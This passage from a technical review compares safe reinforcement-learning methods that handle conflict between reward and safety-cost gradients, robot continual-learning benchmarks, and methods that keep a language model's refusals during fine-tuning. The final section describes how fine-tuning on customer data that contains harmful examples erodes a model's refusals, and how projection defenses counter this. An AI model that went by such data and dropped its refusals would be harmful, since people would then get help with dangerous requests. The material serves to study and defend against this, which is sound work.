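This affects how to read a second ablation, on the humanoid task, in which PCRPO beat a variant that used "gradient surgery". If the variant followed the one-sided formula, the result is evidence that projecting both directions works better than projecting only the safe one, not that PCRPO improves on PCGrad.

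### ESPO: more samples when gradients conflict

Gu and colleagues keep the three regimes in their method, ESPO (efficient safe policy optimization), but let the weights on the two directions vary. They also change the amount of experience that the agent collects. With a default batch size X, the next batch has

X (1 + ζ⁺) samples if the gradients conflict inside the band, and X (1 + ζ⁻) otherwise,

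where ζ⁺ is positive and ζ⁻ negative. The idea is that a balanced direction is harder to find when the objectives oppose each other, so more data are worth their price.

On three Safety-MuJoCo tasks, ESPO used 5.1 to 6.2 million samples, while CRPO and PCRPO used 8 million. On the hopper and ant tasks in OmniSafe, it used 7.3 and 7.6 million, while PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian used 10 million. Across these tasks, ESPO used 23% to 36% fewer samples. In Gu and colleagues' learning curves, it also reached higher reward than CRPO and PCRPO on the Safety-MuJoCo tasks, without a loss of safety.

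The ESPO paper reports that 99.4% of the method's steps were at least partly aimed at increasing the reward. That figure is not directly comparable with CRPO's 35.6%, because it includes steps that combine the reward and cost gradients, some of which may occur with the cost slightly above the limit. The paper also proves that, for finite sets of states and actions, the shortfall in reward and the excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. CRPO has the same rate, and the ESPO paper extends it to PCRPO.

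ESPO's rule depends on the angle between the reward and cost gradients but not on the size of a violation. When the cost is far above its limit, the agent follows only the cost gradient and collects the smaller batch, even though an accurate cost gradient may matter most then.

### COX-Q: conflict between actions during exploration

COX-Q, from *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), addresses conflict before the network's weights change. It learns from stored experience and uses a separate policy to collect that experience. In each state, critics estimate how the future reward and cost would change with the chosen action. Let q_r and q_cost be the gradients of these estimates with respect to the action. The exploring agent shifts its average action from μ to

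μ + η Σ q*,

where Σ is the covariance of the policy's random actions and q* is the exploration direction. If the predicted cost is within the limit, q* is simply q_r. If not, the algorithm starts from q_r − λ q_cost, where λ is the current penalty weight, and finds the nearest direction that neither lowers the predicted reward nor raises the predicted cost. It then shortens the step so that the predicted cost does not cross the limit, or, if it is already over, so that exploration does not raise it further.

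The main test used a driving simulator. The developers set the cost limit near zero, partly so that the reward and cost gradients would conflict often. A comparison agent had the same kind of critics as COX-Q but a different exploration rule. In 2,000 test drives through an intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions and the comparison agent had 18. During training, COX-Q had 1,123 unsafe events and the comparison agent had 3,589. When overtaking, the two agents collided about equally often, but the comparison agent ran out of time on 887 drives and COX-Q on none. CAL, an earlier method that relies on cautious cost estimates, had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three driving scenarios. The developers trained each agent only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

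In simulated navigation, the reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 exploration steps. Removing the special exploration rule made little difference, and underestimated costs were the larger problem.

COX-Q compares reward and cost for one action in one state. Two objectives can also interfere because the network uses the same weights for different states, even if each state has an action that suits both objectives. A test in action space cannot detect this interference. Conflict between a new task and an old one may well be of this kind.

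### GCR-PPO: priority for task objectives

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* presents GCR-PPO, an algorithm that splits a robot's reward into its terms and estimates a gradient for each. Some terms measure success at the task, and others are regularisers, such as penalties for torque or approaching joint limits. If a regulariser's gradient conflicts with a task gradient, the algorithm projects the regulariser's gradient to remove the conflict and leaves the task gradient unchanged. It treats conflicts within either group symmetrically, as PCGrad does, and then sums the resulting gradients.

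GCR-PPO earned more reward than ordinary PPO on 10 of 13 tasks from IsaacLab, a robot simulation suite, with an average improvement of 4.6%. Four of the gains and one of the losses were statistically significant. Improvement tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicting pairs of terms (rank correlation 0.74). The largest gain, 34%, was on the task with by far the most conflict, which averaged about 31 conflicting pairs. But tasks with more terms also have more possible pairs, so the effect of conflict is hard to separate from that of complexity. The developers found no significant correlation between conflict and improvement within two further groups of tasks, humanoid running and throwing with added style objectives.

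The priority rule made almost no difference on IsaacLab, where a version without it improved on PPO by 4.8%. It mattered much more on the added tasks. Running improved by 80% with the rule and 31% without it, while throwing improved by 3% with the rule and fell by 65% without it.

This priority should be reversed when the cost represents a safety limit, such as a robot's joint-limit penalty that protects people or hardware. Treating the cost in the worked example as a regulariser gives the update (2.36, 4.48), which raises the cost by 0.236 per step, compared with 0.2 for the plain sum. That update is twice the one-sided update that the PCRPO paper attributes to PCGrad. Reversing the priority gives (−1, 4), which lowers the cost by 0.1 and still raises the reward by 1.3.

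### The boundary-seeking gradient

Fan and colleagues also project the reward gradient, but they add a term that depends on the distance to the limit. Their method, BSPG (boundary-seeking policy gradient), uses the update

g_r − (⟨g_r, g_cost⟩ / ‖g_cost‖²) g_cost − b (J_c − d) g_cost / ‖g_cost‖,

where b sets the strength of the last term. The first two terms are the one-sided projection. The last term lowers the cost if it is above the limit and raises it if it is below. With b = 1 in the worked example, a policy at a cost of 24 takes the step 0.1 × (1, 4), gaining 1.9 in reward and raising the cost to 24.1. From a cost of 26 it gains 1.3 and lowers the cost to 25.9. In both cases, each step closes a tenth of the gap.

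Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the limit from either side if the gradients are exact, the cost gradient never vanishes and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Their proof tracks the squared gap between the cost and the limit. The last term reduces this squared gap in proportion to its size, and the errors from curvature add up to a finite total because the step sizes shrink. On the one navigation task they tested, BSPG earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO, the two methods that had settled well inside the limit.

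BSPG's update raises a low cost even when this means less reward. Suppose g_cost is (−1, 0), so there is no conflict and a plain step would gain 2.5 in reward while lowering the cost by 0.3. From a cost of 24, BSPG steps along (−1, 4) instead, gaining only 1.3 in reward and raising the cost by 0.1. Fan and colleagues argue for seeking the boundary by assuming that the best policy lies on it. Even if the best policy does lie there, some steps toward the boundary may not be useful.

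### The cone-constrained update

Hao and colleagues' method, CCPO (cone-constrained policy optimization), changes both the safety signal and the weights in the projected update. Instead of an expected cost, it lowers a risk value F between 0 and 1. If s(x) measures how unsafe state x is now and x′ is the next state, then

F(x) = s(x) + γ (1 − s(x)) E[F(x′)].

In the exact version, F is zero only if the policy stays safe from x onward. Let g_risk be the direction that lowers the average risk fastest. When it conflicts with g_r, CCPO projects both, as PCRPO does, and then weights each projected direction by the length of the other's original gradient:

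(‖g_risk‖ g_r⁺ + ‖g_r‖ g_risk⁺) / (‖g_r‖ + ‖g_risk‖),

where ⁺ marks a projected direction. This makes the two contributions equally long. If the gradients are almost exactly opposed, CCPO follows g_risk alone.

With −g_cost in place of g_risk, CCPO's update in the worked example is (−0.53, 1.07). A step lowers the cost by 0.053, more than PCRPO's 0.032, but raises the reward by only 0.27, compared with PCRPO's 0.8. CCPO has the advantage when the reward gradient is large and the cost is curved. If g_r grows to (30, 40) and the cost again includes half the square of the second weight, PCRPO's combined step raises the cost by 2.0, while CCPO's lowers it by 0.055.

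With exact gradients and a small enough step, PCRPO guarantees only that reward minus cost improves, so it permits this increase in cost because the reward rises by 80. Hao and colleagues' guarantee covers reward and risk separately, and the largest step it permits depends on the curvature but not on the angle between the gradients or their relative lengths.

On the four navigation tasks, CCPO's violation rates were 4.9%, 0.5%, 0.3% and 4.5%, all lower than PCRPO's. Its reward was also higher than PCRPO's on every task except the racecar. In an emergency-braking test with 15 starting states, CCPO always stopped in time, at a cost averaging 1% above the best possible. CPO also always stopped in time, but its cost was 39% above the best possible. CUP and PPO-Lagrangian each failed from at least one starting state. CCPO differs from PCRPO in its safety signal as well as its weights, so these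 results do not show how much the new projection contributes.

### When the cost comes from an earlier task

All of these experiments measure the cost on the same task that supplies the reward. Like CUP, the methods would not respond if a retained cost rose. In the kitchen without a mug, PCRPO would take only reward steps, however strongly g_new conflicted with the old cost. ESPO would do the same with smaller batches. CCPO uses only the reward direction when the risk direction is zero, and BSPG's theory does not cover a cost gradient of zero. Each method would need old-task data to detect the conflict and to choose which update to apply.

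The methods also leave different amounts of slack for the next task. BSPG aims for none, PCRPO can settle near the lower edge of its band, and CCPO keeps reducing risk without reference to a limit. None of the experiments trained these policies on a second task to see which stayed safe longest. ESPO's batch sizes relate conflict to the amount of data an agent needs, and GCR-PPO's correlation relates it to the benefit of removing it, but neither result relates conflict to later violations. Testing that relationship would require training on a new reward without any correction, measuring the conflict with the old cost during training, and then running the final policy on the old task.

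## Safety limits carried through a sequence of robot tasks

Coursey and colleagues came close to testing for this conflict with Safe Continual World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm moves from task to task but must never tip over a coffee mug. They trained agents on the whole sequence of tasks, with and without safety methods, and recorded safety costs and task success but not gradients.

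### The mug benchmark and Safe EWC

A robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. Each turn at a task lasts 2 million time steps. A mug stands between the arm and its goal, in a random position that the agent can observe. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so it is 90 when the mug lies on its side. Coursey and colleagues ran each algorithm with five random seeds.

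They compared CPO, which limits the predicted cost of each update on the current task, with a method of their own called Safe EWC. Safe EWC subtracts the cost from the reward, so the agent trains on r − βc with β = 5. It also adds a penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method against forgetting:

(λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)².

Here θ_i* is the value of weight i at the end of an earlier task, and λ sets the overall strength. The importance F_i measures how strongly weight i affected the policy's choices on that task. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the actions taken.

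This penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with a pull that starts at zero and grows with distance. F_i is a square and has no sign, so the penalty resists a change that would lower the old cost as strongly as one that would raise it. In the worked example, suppose λF_i is 3 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The new reward pushes the first weight with a strength of 3, so the weight comes to rest at a distance of 1, where the old cost is exactly 25. If g_new doubled, the weight would come to rest at a distance of 2, and the cost would be 26. EWC therefore doesn't take into account whether the new reward conflicts with the old cost, or what the cost limit is.

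### Success and cost on the three tasks

CPO succeeded 85% of the time, averaged over the tasks, with a total cost of about 68,800, while Safe EWC succeeded 14% of the time with a total cost of about 25,000. Total cost is the sum of the costs logged during training, divided by the number of visits to the task, so it measures the harm done while learning, not how safe the final policy is on old tasks. The table gives the results by task, with standard deviations for the costs.

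| Task | CPO success | CPO total cost | Safe EWC success | Safe EWC total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faucet | 65% | 106,108 ± 39,016 | 3% | 16,750 ± 4,496 |
| Button | 100% | 8,388 ± 14,744 | 39% | 42,172 ± 30,739 |
| Drawer | 90% | 91,957 ± 134,588 | 0% | 16,121 ± 13,977 |
| All three | 85% | 68,818 ± 92,071 | 14% | 25,014 ± 23,110 |

Safe EWC had a clearly lower cost on the faucet task, but it hardly ever closed the faucet, and an arm that never reaches its goal has fewer chances to hit a mug on the way. CPPO-PID, a Lagrangian method that adjusts its penalty weight with a feedback controller, had an even lower total cost, about 18,100, and succeeded 1% of the time. On the button task, CPO did better than Safe EWC on both cost and success.

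Safe EWC's low success comes from its cost penalty, because the same algorithm without it, PPO with EWC, succeeded 88% of the time, about as often as plain PPO. The penalty may be too large. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) obtained the penalty weight β = 5 by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost on running tasks, where the cost was 1 for each step above a speed limit. On the new benchmark, the same β subtracts 5 from the reward for every degree of tilt, or 450 per step for a mug lying flat.

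The cost limit for CPO and the Lagrangian methods also came from the running tasks. Coursey and colleagues kept it at 25 because a tilt of 25 degrees seemed acceptable. But their formulation applies the limit to the total cost over an episode. A tilt of one degree for 25 of an episode's 500 steps would reach the limit, so the robot can hardly touch the mug without violating the constraint.

Safe EWC did much better on two benchmarks that kept the original kind of cost, in which a simulated cheetah and ant lose and regain legs. On the cheetah, it earned a reward of 1,631 with a total cost of 393, compared with CPO's 1,536 and 496. On the ant, the rewards were about equal, but Safe EWC's cost was 312, compared with 886 for CPO.

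None of these comparisons isolates EWC's contribution to safety, because none includes PPO with the cost-adjusted reward but without EWC. PPO with EWC had a total cost of about 130,300 on the arm, slightly more than plain PPO, but neither agent had learned to protect the mug, so EWC had no safe behavior to preserve.

Coursey and colleagues also tried a version of EWC that scales each stored step's contribution by 1/(1 + cost) when it calculates the importance of the network's weights. Weights that mattered mainly in unsafe steps are then freer to change. This version succeeded 79% of the time on the arm, with a total cost of about 126,300, so freeing those weights evidently did not move them in a safer direction.

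### What the cost spikes say about conflict

CPO's safety cost spiked when the arm first moved from the faucet to the button, and again when it returned to the button later in the sequence. Safe EWC had no comparable spikes, but its total cost on the button task was five times CPO's.

Coursey and colleagues first attribute CPO's violations to the change in dynamics, then conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward signal changes. A new task on this benchmark changes both the object on the table and the reward for moving it, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would leave every object in place and change only the reward.

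When the first button task began, the agent had trained only on the faucet and had never handled a button. Any excess cost in the first episodes, before an update, therefore came from poor transfer rather than forgetting. Only the second spike could reflect forgetting of a limit the agent had learned for the button task. Between the two spikes, the agent had trained on the drawer and on the faucet again, and those updates might have conflicted with safe behaviour near the button.

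The updates might also have done harm without gradient conflict at the first step, through curvature or sampling noise. The mug stayed on the table throughout, so CPO kept constraining its tilt, but only in drawer and faucet situations. Coursey and colleagues report no angles between gradients, and none of their eight algorithms removes the conflicting component of a gradient, so their results don't show what caused the spikes.

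### The ablation that moved the penalty

In another experiment on the cheetah, Coursey and colleagues moved the cost penalty from the reward to the training loss, adding β × cost with the same β. The total cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other loss terms, and conclude that it belongs in the reward.

The penalty seems to have had no effect on training. With the penalty in the loss, the reward was 2036.6 ± 555.9, the normalised forgetting 0.242 and the total cost 6422.6 ± 3476.4. PPO with EWC and no cost term has exactly the same results, to the last digit. Even a weak penalty would have altered the weights slightly, and the results would have diverged over millions of training steps.

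The likeliest reason is that the added term carried no policy gradient. This is an inference from the matching figures, which Coursey and colleagues do not discuss. The environment returns each cost as a plain number, and differentiating a recorded number with respect to the weights gives zero. A cost gradient also needs the slope of each action's log-probability, which PPO supplies automatically when the cost is part of the reward. (A copying error in the table would also explain the match.)

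Under either explanation, the ablation compares a penalty with no penalty, so it gives no evidence about whether the penalty should go in the reward or the loss. A correctly differentiated cost term in the loss would move the policy in the direction g_r − 5 g_cost, as the adjusted reward does, apart from details such as how PPO scales its advantages. In the worked example, this update is (−2, 4), which raises reward by 1.0 per step and lowers the current cost by 0.2.

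### SafeAdapt: a certified box of weights

Anisimov and colleagues, who demonstrated the loss of safety on the frozen lake, also developed SafeAdapt, a method that prevents it. SafeAdapt finds a region around the old policy's weights in which every policy is provably safe on the old task, and keeps all later training inside it. The region, which they call a Rashomon set, is a box that allows each weight θ_i to move by at most α_i in either direction.

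The method starts from its list of the old task's dangerous states and the safe actions in each. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action is a safe one in every listed state. This condition has no useful gradient, so SafeAdapt uses a stricter one, based on the total probability of the safe actions. If M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state, that total must exceed

M / (1 + M).

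On the frozen lake there are four possible moves, so M is at most 3 and the threshold at most 0.75. In a square with three safe moves, if their total probability is above 0.75, at least one of them has a probability above 0.25. The unsafe move then has less than 0.25, so it cannot be the most probable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With one safe move at 0.4 and two unsafe ones at 0.3 each, the policy would choose the safe move and still fail the test.

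SafeAdapt checks the condition for the whole box at once by interval bound propagation. This technique starts with the range allowed for each weight and calculates the range of possible outputs of each layer in turn. The final ranges contain the outputs of every policy in the box, so if the worst case passes the test, every policy does. SafeAdapt chooses the widths α_i to maximize the volume of the box while the worst case still passes.

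SafeAdapt then trains on the new task with PPO as usual, but after each update it clips any weight outside its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. The guarantee covers every combination of weights within these ranges, so it holds after every update regardless of the step size, the curvature or the noise in the reward gradient.

The guarantee applies only to an agent that always takes its most probable action. An agent that samples its actions, as PPO does during training, can still choose an unsafe one. The guarantee also does not cover the new task, where the agent may fall into holes while it learns, and it does not ensure that the box contains a policy that solves that task.

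The box exists only if the old policy passes the test in every dangerous state, including those it never visits. Anisimov and colleagues therefore gave their policies an extra round of supervised training on safe actions before computing the box.

### Results on the grids

On the original frozen-lake layouts, all the adapted agents solved the new task in every run. On the old layout, SafeAdapt avoided the holes in all ten runs, EWC in six and unprotected PPO in one. The old policy was safe to begin with, so this comparison does measure whether EWC preserves safe behavior. EWC helped but wasn't reliable. SafeAdapt also reached the old goal in nine of ten runs.

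On the apple-collecting task, SafeAdapt made a safe choice in every risky situation and earned a reward of 0.96 on the new layout, the same as unprotected training. Its reward on the old layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91, also the same as without protection.

Anisimov and colleagues then tested larger lakes with a different arrangement of holes, using the same network size throughout.

| Grid | Method | Dangerous squares handled safely | Safe episodes on old layout | Success on new layout |
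|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | Unprotected PPO | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | EWC | 67% | 30% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 × 6 | Unprotected PPO | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 × 6 | EWC | 74% | 10% | 100% |
| 6 × 6 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | Unprotected PPO | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

EWC handled a larger share of the dangerous squares on the larger grids but still fell in during most episodes, since one bad square on the route is enough. SafeAdapt's success on the new task dropped on the largest grid. (The averages there fit seven successes in eight runs better than any result from the stated ten.)

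The method needs a complete list of dangerous states. This is practical for an 8 × 8 grid, which has only 64 squares, but not for the mug benchmark in its present form, because its positions are continuous. Interval bounds also become looser as networks get deeper, because each layer's calculation uses the worst case for every input separately. The certified box can then be much smaller than the true safe region. Anisimov and colleagues suggest tighter verification methods, which need more computation, and probabilistic guarantees for larger problems.

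The experiments also include only one change of task. The obvious way to add a third task is to certify a second box around the new weights and keep training inside the overlap of the two boxes. The overlap can't be larger than the first box, so after a few tasks an agent might have too little room left to learn another.

### SCPO: a safe region from sampled rollouts

Cao and colleagues' method, SCPO, needs no list of dangerous states because it tests each new policy on chosen scenarios. For each scenario, it records a safety measure g, where g ≤ 0 means safe. The earlier example of their curvature constraint used the exact gradient of the cost, but the practical algorithm estimates the constraint from stored recent updates Δ_1, …, Δ_m and the safety measures they produced.

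SCPO then looks for the combination Δ = Σ ξ_i Δ_i that is nearest to the update the learner wanted and satisfies

(1 − Σ ξ_i) g(θ) + Σ ξ_i g(θ + Δ_i) + (ℓ/2)(‖Δ‖² + Σ |ξ_i| ‖Δ_i‖²) ≤ 0.

The first two terms estimate the safety measure at the new weights from the measured values. The last term adds a margin for curvature, where ℓ bounds how fast the gradient of g can change. The problem has one unknown for each stored update, regardless of the network's size. If the new policy fails the test, SCPO raises ℓ and tries again, so a policy that starts safe on the scenarios stays safe on them.

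In the worked example, let g be the old cost minus 25, and suppose the store contains only plain steps. After three steps the cost is 24.9, so g is −0.1. A fourth full step would raise g to 0.2. With no curvature, the condition becomes −0.1 + 0.3 ξ ≤ 0, so SCPO takes a third of the step. It then stops at the limit because no combination of the stored updates points along (0, 4), a direction that would raise the reward without raising the cost. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is conservative and generates no new directions for improvement. In real training, noise makes the stored updates more varied, which should help.

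The SCPO experiments used two small problems, neither of which involved a sequence of tasks. In the first, a network had to fit a curve that partly lay outside the allowed range of −1.4 to 1.4. It followed the curve where that was safe and levelled off at the boundary. In the second, a controller for a simple moving object imitated a deliberately harmful expert. The trained controller moved toward the expert's behaviour but kept the safe region of its starting controller, while the expert failed from a large part of that region.

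### How these methods differ from removing conflict

SafeAdapt and SCPO allow an update to raise the old cost as long as the resulting policy stays in the safe region. Gradient projection, as in GEM, blocks any rise. The table compares four steps in the worked example, starting from a cost of 24. It assumes a certified box that lets the first weight move by 1 and the second move freely.

| Method | Reward gained | Old cost |
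|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 10.0 | 25.2 |
| One-sided gradient projection | 6.4 | 24.0 |
| EWC with λF_i = 3 on the first weight | 8.7 | 24.8 |
| Certified box | 9.4 | 25.0 |
| SCPO with only plain steps stored | 8.3 | 25.0 |

The box works well here because the old cost depends on a single weight, so the edge of the box coincides with the true limit. When the cost depends on both weights, a certified box can block harmless updates. Suppose g_cost is (1, 1) and the slack is 1. The largest box then lets each weight move by only 0.5, since both might rise together. If g_new is (3, −3), its inner product with g_cost is zero, so there is no conflict. Gradient projection would let training continue indefinitely, but clipping stops it at the second step.

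Gradient projection has the opposite weakness, because curvature or a poor estimate of g_cost can let a harmful update through. SafeAdapt avoids both sources of error by proving safety over a whole region, and SCPO reduces them by testing the new policy before accepting it. These methods need a complete list of the old task's dangers, or scenarios from it that researchers can still run. Researchers could also use that information to estimate g_cost more accurately, so the published results do not show that the new methods would beat gradient projection if it had the same information.

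### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have logged g_new against g_cost as an agent moves from one task to the next. The earlier methods that Hao and colleagues discuss as related work all coordinate objectives or constraints that the agent trains on at the same time.

Such logging is practical within a single task. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which introduces a method for tasks that should have no violations, reports the angles between each algorithm's updates and the reward and cost gradients. CPO's updates were mostly at angles of about 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient, which suggests that CPO spent much of its training recovering from violations instead of improving reward.

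Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment on a sequence of tasks, combining PCRPO's projection with EWC in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They trained a robot arm in simulation to reach four targets without turning its joints too far, then adapted the policy to one target at a time, with ten updates for each. According to *Who Improves the Robot?*, the arm adapted with less forgetting and kept its average costs under control. But the projection compares the reward and cost gradients for the current target only. EWC protects the other targets, and it does not test for conflict.

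Sparse costs may make measurements of gradient conflict noisy. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* found few conflicts in simulated navigation. One suggested reason was that most gradients were close to zero, so their directions were largely random. The mug example has the same problem, because the mug's tilt is zero until something touches it.

The frozen lake would be an easier place to start. It has so few squares that, after every update on the new layout, researchers could calculate the exact chance of falling into a hole on the old layout and the gradient of that chance. They would need to compare runs that end safely with runs that don't. Unprotected training on the original layouts stayed safe in only one of ten runs, so a test would need more layouts or shorter training.

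## Projecting fine-tuning updates to keep a language model's refusals

Researchers can test old safety training more easily in a language model than in a robot, because they can easily store harmful requests and give the model the same ones at any point in later training.

A language model is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and customers then often fine-tune them, or train them further on examples of a particular task. The retained objective is refusal, and the new one is the customer's task.

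Fine-tuning only partly matches the reward-and-cost setting. Most studies use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, so there is no reward and both objectives are losses. The gradient of the task loss corresponds to −g_new and the gradient of a loss on refusals to g_cost, so the two conflict when their inner product is negative. There is usually also no limit d, and these methods, like GEM, are meant to keep the old loss from rising, whatever its level. The loss on refusals also differs from the outcome that matters, the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

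### SafeGrad

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider a company that fine-tunes its model on a customer's data, some of which teach the model to answer harmful requests. The company has a small set of harmful requests of its own, 100 by default. At each training step, SafeGrad

1. computes g_user, the gradient of the task loss, on a batch of the customer's data;
2. computes g_align, the gradient of an alignment loss, on a batch of the company's harmful requests;
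3. applies the one-sided projection to g_user if its inner product with g_align is negative, and otherwise leaves it alone;
4. adds ρ g_align, with ρ = 1 by default, and steps against the sum.

The alignment loss is the KL divergence between the original model's token probabilities and the current model's, averaged over the harmful requests. It uses the probabilities the original model gave to every possible token, whereas an ordinary supervised loss would train the model only on the words of a sample refusal.

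This loss and its gradient are both zero when fine-tuning starts, because the two models are still identical. SafeGrad therefore cannot detect a conflict until the model's weights have changed. Suppose the divergence in the worked example is half the square of the distance the first weight has moved. The first step is then an ordinary fine-tuning step, which moves that weight by 0.3 and raises the old cost from 24 to 24.3. From then on g_align is nonzero, the projection removes the task gradient's component for the first weight, and the added alignment term shrinks the displacement by a tenth per step. With the alignment term but no projection, the weight would keep moving until it was 3 away from its starting value, where the old cost would be 27.

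The KL loss penalises departures from the original model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was safe. Like the EWC penalty, it also discourages changes that would lower the old safety cost.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, and varied the share of harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests that another model judged unsafe, and the average accuracy on the task. SafeInstr mixes refusals into the customer's data, Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety data, and PTST leaves out the model's safety instructions during fine-tuning and restores them afterwards.

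| Method | 5% harmful data | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 94.1 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad kept unsafe answers below 5% at every share and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Across the same five mixtures, it reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 53.1% to 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 45.5% to 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. On school mathematics problems, the Gemma model was more accurate with SafeGrad (66.2%) than with plain fine-tuning (60.0%).

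The cosine between g_user and g_align was 0.02 when the customer's data contained nothing harmful. It fell to −0.05 with 25% harmful data, −0.09 with 50%, −0.13 with 75% and −0.16 when all the data were harmful. In a training run with 25% harmful data, the cosine was negative throughout before projection and zero afterwards, as the formula ensures. If that run used the KL loss, part of the persistent conflict comes from the loss itself, because its gradient opposes any task that keeps moving the model's answers to harmful requests away from the original ones.

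These cosines are small. By the first-order rule, removing a conflict of 0.05 loses only 0.25% of the progress on the task, and removing one of 0.16 loses under 3%, which fits the small drop in accuracy. Yet after plain fine-tuning on the 25% mixture, the model gave unsafe answers more than half the time. A slight conflict could add up over the roughly 1,000 training steps.

The experiments leave it uncertain how much the projection itself contributes. With 20% harmful data, 32.7% of SafeInstr's answers were unsafe, compared with 11.7% for SafeGrad with an ordinary refusal loss and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the KL loss. But SafeInstr also gives refusals much less weight, since they make up only a small part of its training data, while SafeGrad adds a full alignment gradient at every step. Yi and colleagues report no run that adds the KL gradient without projecting, a comparison that is needed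 given Kurin and colleagues' results. The KL version used almost four times as much GPU memory and time as plain fine-tuning, and the version with the ordinary loss used about twice as much.

SafeGrad's test responds to harmful data in the customer's fine-tuning set. It would seldom trigger on clean data, such as the data with a cosine of 0.02, even though harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

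### A safety subspace from one example

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, remove the part of each fine-tuning update that conflicts with a small set of safety directions, rather than with a single gradient. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), rests on three findings: safety gradients lie in a low-dimensional subspace while task gradients spread over many dimensions, the two subspaces often conflict, and a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. They prove that SPF limits how far safety can drift while the task loss still converges. In their tests, SPF recovered nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the fine-tuning data were adversarial.

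*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with many of the same researchers, measures this structure. The researchers took the gradient of the loss on one refusal, to a question about bypassing security checks. They split the gradient for each weight matrix into rank-one matrices and ordered these by size. The largest 20 held 86% of the gradient's squared length in Llama-2-7B and between 92% and 95% in three other models. The subspace from this one refusal overlapped with the subspace from the whole safety set by 0.85 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 means that one contains the other.

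Low-rank gradients alone are weak evidence that safety is special, because each token contributes one rank-one component to the gradient of a weight matrix, and a short refusal has few tokens. A fair comparison needs the same number of task examples, of the same length. Overlap between the gradient subspaces of different refusals is better evidence, provided the subspaces are small, since a large enough subspace overlaps with almost any other.

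*Safety at One Shot* uses the single example to repair the model after fine-tuning, rather than to project updates during it. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 1.5% to 95.5%, and ten passes over the one refusal brought it down to zero. For Mistral-7B, the share rose from 23.6% to 98.5%, then fell to 16.4%, below its original level. Accuracy on the customers' tasks hardly changed, so the models had not started to refuse everything. However, none of the measures tests whether they refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. If ten passes over one example are enough, a company may not need to project every update, but repair works only if someone does it before anyone uses the model.

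Zhang, He and colleagues describe the main safety directions as nearly opposite to harmful gradients. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of only −0.16 for entirely harmful data. These findings can both be true if the opposition is strong within the small safety subspace, but most of the harmful gradient lies outside it and affects wording, format and subject matter. In that case, a cosine over all the weights understates the conflict that affects refusals.

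### OGPSA and the priority of general abilities

Safety training can itself damage what a model learned earlier, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat general ability as the old task and safety as the new one. Their method, OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment), computes gradients on small sets of general data, typically one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness with about 200 examples each. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those gradients, OGPSA replaces the safety gradient g_safe with

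g_safe − U (Uᵀ g_safe).

In the worked example, if the reward stands for general ability, OGPSA gives the same projected safe direction as PCGrad. Unlike SafeGrad, OGPSA projects whether or not the gradients conflict. If the safe direction were (1, 0), a plain safety step would also raise the reward by 0.3, and OGPSA's projection would remove that gain.

SafeGrad and OGPSA both protect what the model learned first, which is safety for SafeGrad and general ability for OGPSA. A developer could use OGPSA when adding refusals to a capable model and SafeGrad when a customer later fine-tunes it.

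Sun and colleagues trained two models on safety data, first on example answers and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score for following instructions was 67.3 before safety training, 43.3 after standard training and 57.7 after training with OGPSA. OGPSA scored lower than standard training on safety, with 94.5 against 99.9 on StrongReject, a test of refusals, and 45.8 against 59.4 on WildChat, another safety test.

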